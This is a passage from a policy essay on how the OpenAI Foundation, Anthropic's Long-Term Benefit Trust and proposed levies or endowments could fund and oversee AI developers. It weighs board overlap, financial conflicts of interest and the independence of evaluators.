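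The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest parallel to OpenAI's arrangement. It controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and spends its share of the profits largely on science and health. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. But the claim about independence needs qualifying, because the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, is a former chief executive of the company and also became its chair in November 2025.

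Sørensen took over because the foundation had forced out Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors, which shows that a controlling nonprofit can act decisively. But the foundation acted for commercial reasons, as the company was losing ground to a competitor. The case does not show that a foundation would give up profits to prevent harm. It also illustrates the financial risk, since the company's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024.

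A levy does not depend on donors being generous or well governed. British gambling companies used to donate voluntarily to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, and some gave as little as £1. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets. The regulator collects the money, and public bodies, including the National Health Service, decide how to spend it. A company that does not pay can lose its licence.

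A levy at the top British rate on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised about $185 million, or roughly $740 million a year at that pace. New York's RAISE Act takes a small step in this direction by allowing the new state office to charge developers fees. But levies do not guarantee independence. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, and every five years the industry negotiates the fees and review deadlines with the regulator. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if its budget depended on developers' continued cooperation.

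### The OpenAI Foundation as owner and overseer

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than any of the independent funds, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the conditions required another nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. By early November the foundation's news page listed no further board appointments.

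Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, are the only foundation directors who are not also directors of the company. The other nine could outvote them. They may have more influence on the committee, which Christiano also joined. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear its discussions without owing its investors the same duties as a director.

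Christiano's independence is harder to judge. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He also advises the US government's AI standards centre, where he now stays out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The foundation calls him an independent voice. A critic quoted alongside his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with less integrity. That is an opinion about character, and a record of the committee's decisions would be better evidence of his independence.

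A reasonable argument for overlapping boards is that directors who attend the company's meetings learn about a new model early, while a fully separate foundation might hear only what the company chose to tell it. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the public better than an earlier proposal that would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she also says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

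Replacing all nine shared directors would not remove the conflict, because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. Bret Taylor presents this as a strength, telling the public that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. That is true, and a charity that had sold early would have missed an enormous gain. A stake in the company's long-term value may also make directors more anxious to prevent a disaster.

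But if the safety committee delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on its holding, which was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. That is more than all the grants it approved in eight months of 2026. Even a director with no personal stake might hesitate, since the delay would reduce the money available for curing diseases. The director would also see the loss in the accounts but might never see the danger that the delay prevented.

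Once it is able to, the foundation could reduce this conflict by selling shares steadily and investing the proceeds elsewhere. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI already wants it to diversify in case AI valuations fall. The foundation's right to appoint the company's directors does not depend on the size of its 26% stake, so it could in principle sell much of that stake and remain in control. It would then be closer to a regulator, with power over the company but less to gain from its growth.

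### Anthropic's trust and fund

Anthropic has separated oversight from giving. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors but has no charitable money to distribute. The Public Benefit Fund will have that money, but the company will own the fund. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, confirms that the fund is separate from the trust.

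The trustees are well protected from financial pressure. Anthropic says they own none of its stock, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time. A costly safety decision would therefore not make them poorer or shrink a budget they control. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

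Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Between those appointments, Kahn reports, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. The trust still had a vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Cuéllar may be an excellent choice, but an overseer who can move straight to a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A waiting period of a year or two would weaken that incentive.

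A vacancy on the company's board could matter even more. Before the stock market debut, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the three directors elected by the trust had voted against the other three, he would have decided the result. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but it needed to fill the fourth seat to have one.

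Stockholders can also change the trust. Its original design let a large enough majority of them alter its powers without the trustees' consent, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic's reason was that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. After reading the company's October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Many of those employees hold shares, so they would bear some of the financial cost of holding a model back.

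Ben & Jerry's is a cautionary example of this kind of arrangement. The ice cream maker had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it, but Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever removed the brand's chief executive amid a political dispute and merely informed that board. Anthropic's trust is stronger because it elects most of the board, which can replace the chief executive. Still, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's conditions are clearer on this point.

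The fund has none of the trust's protections, since Anthropic will control it outright. In October the company promised to publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported. The trust will have some indirect influence over the fund through the directors it elects. But an LLC does not need outside directors, and Anthropic's registration statement describes the company itself as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from some requirements for independent directors.

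Anthropic defends its fund much as Taylor defends the foundation, by arguing that the public will gain more as the company grows. The design is a good way to raise money for displaced workers or medical research, but it would be a poor way to pay for scrutiny of Anthropic, because the company could stop funding an evaluator that slowed its growth.

### Gifts that would strengthen oversight

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gave $500 million to endow a new institute for testing AI models. The institute would be more independent if the money came in cash, OpenAI could not take it back, and outsiders chose the directors. Like any company-funded research institute, it should set its own research questions and publish without its funder's approval. Spending 5% of the endowment annually would provide $25 million a year, enough for a serious team of engineers.

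The institute would still have no right to enter a laboratory, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each refuse to show it a model. A law requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators would solve this. Such a law would be easier to apply if the evaluators had their own endowment, because neither taxpayers nor the companies they examine would have to pay them. Regulators would still have to decide what to do with the findings.

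Donors could also pay for technical standards, training for government engineers, or lawyers for people harmed by AI products. OpenAI might reasonably dislike funding lawsuits against itself, but a fund that several donors pay into and none controls could support them.

Even a well-designed gift could discourage legislators from paying for oversight. If a privately funded institute already tests the most dangerous models, a state with a tight budget may decide it doesn't need its own testers. The institute's founders could reduce this risk by announcing from the start that public regulators will take over the testing after, say, five years, so that legislators know when they will have to pay for it.
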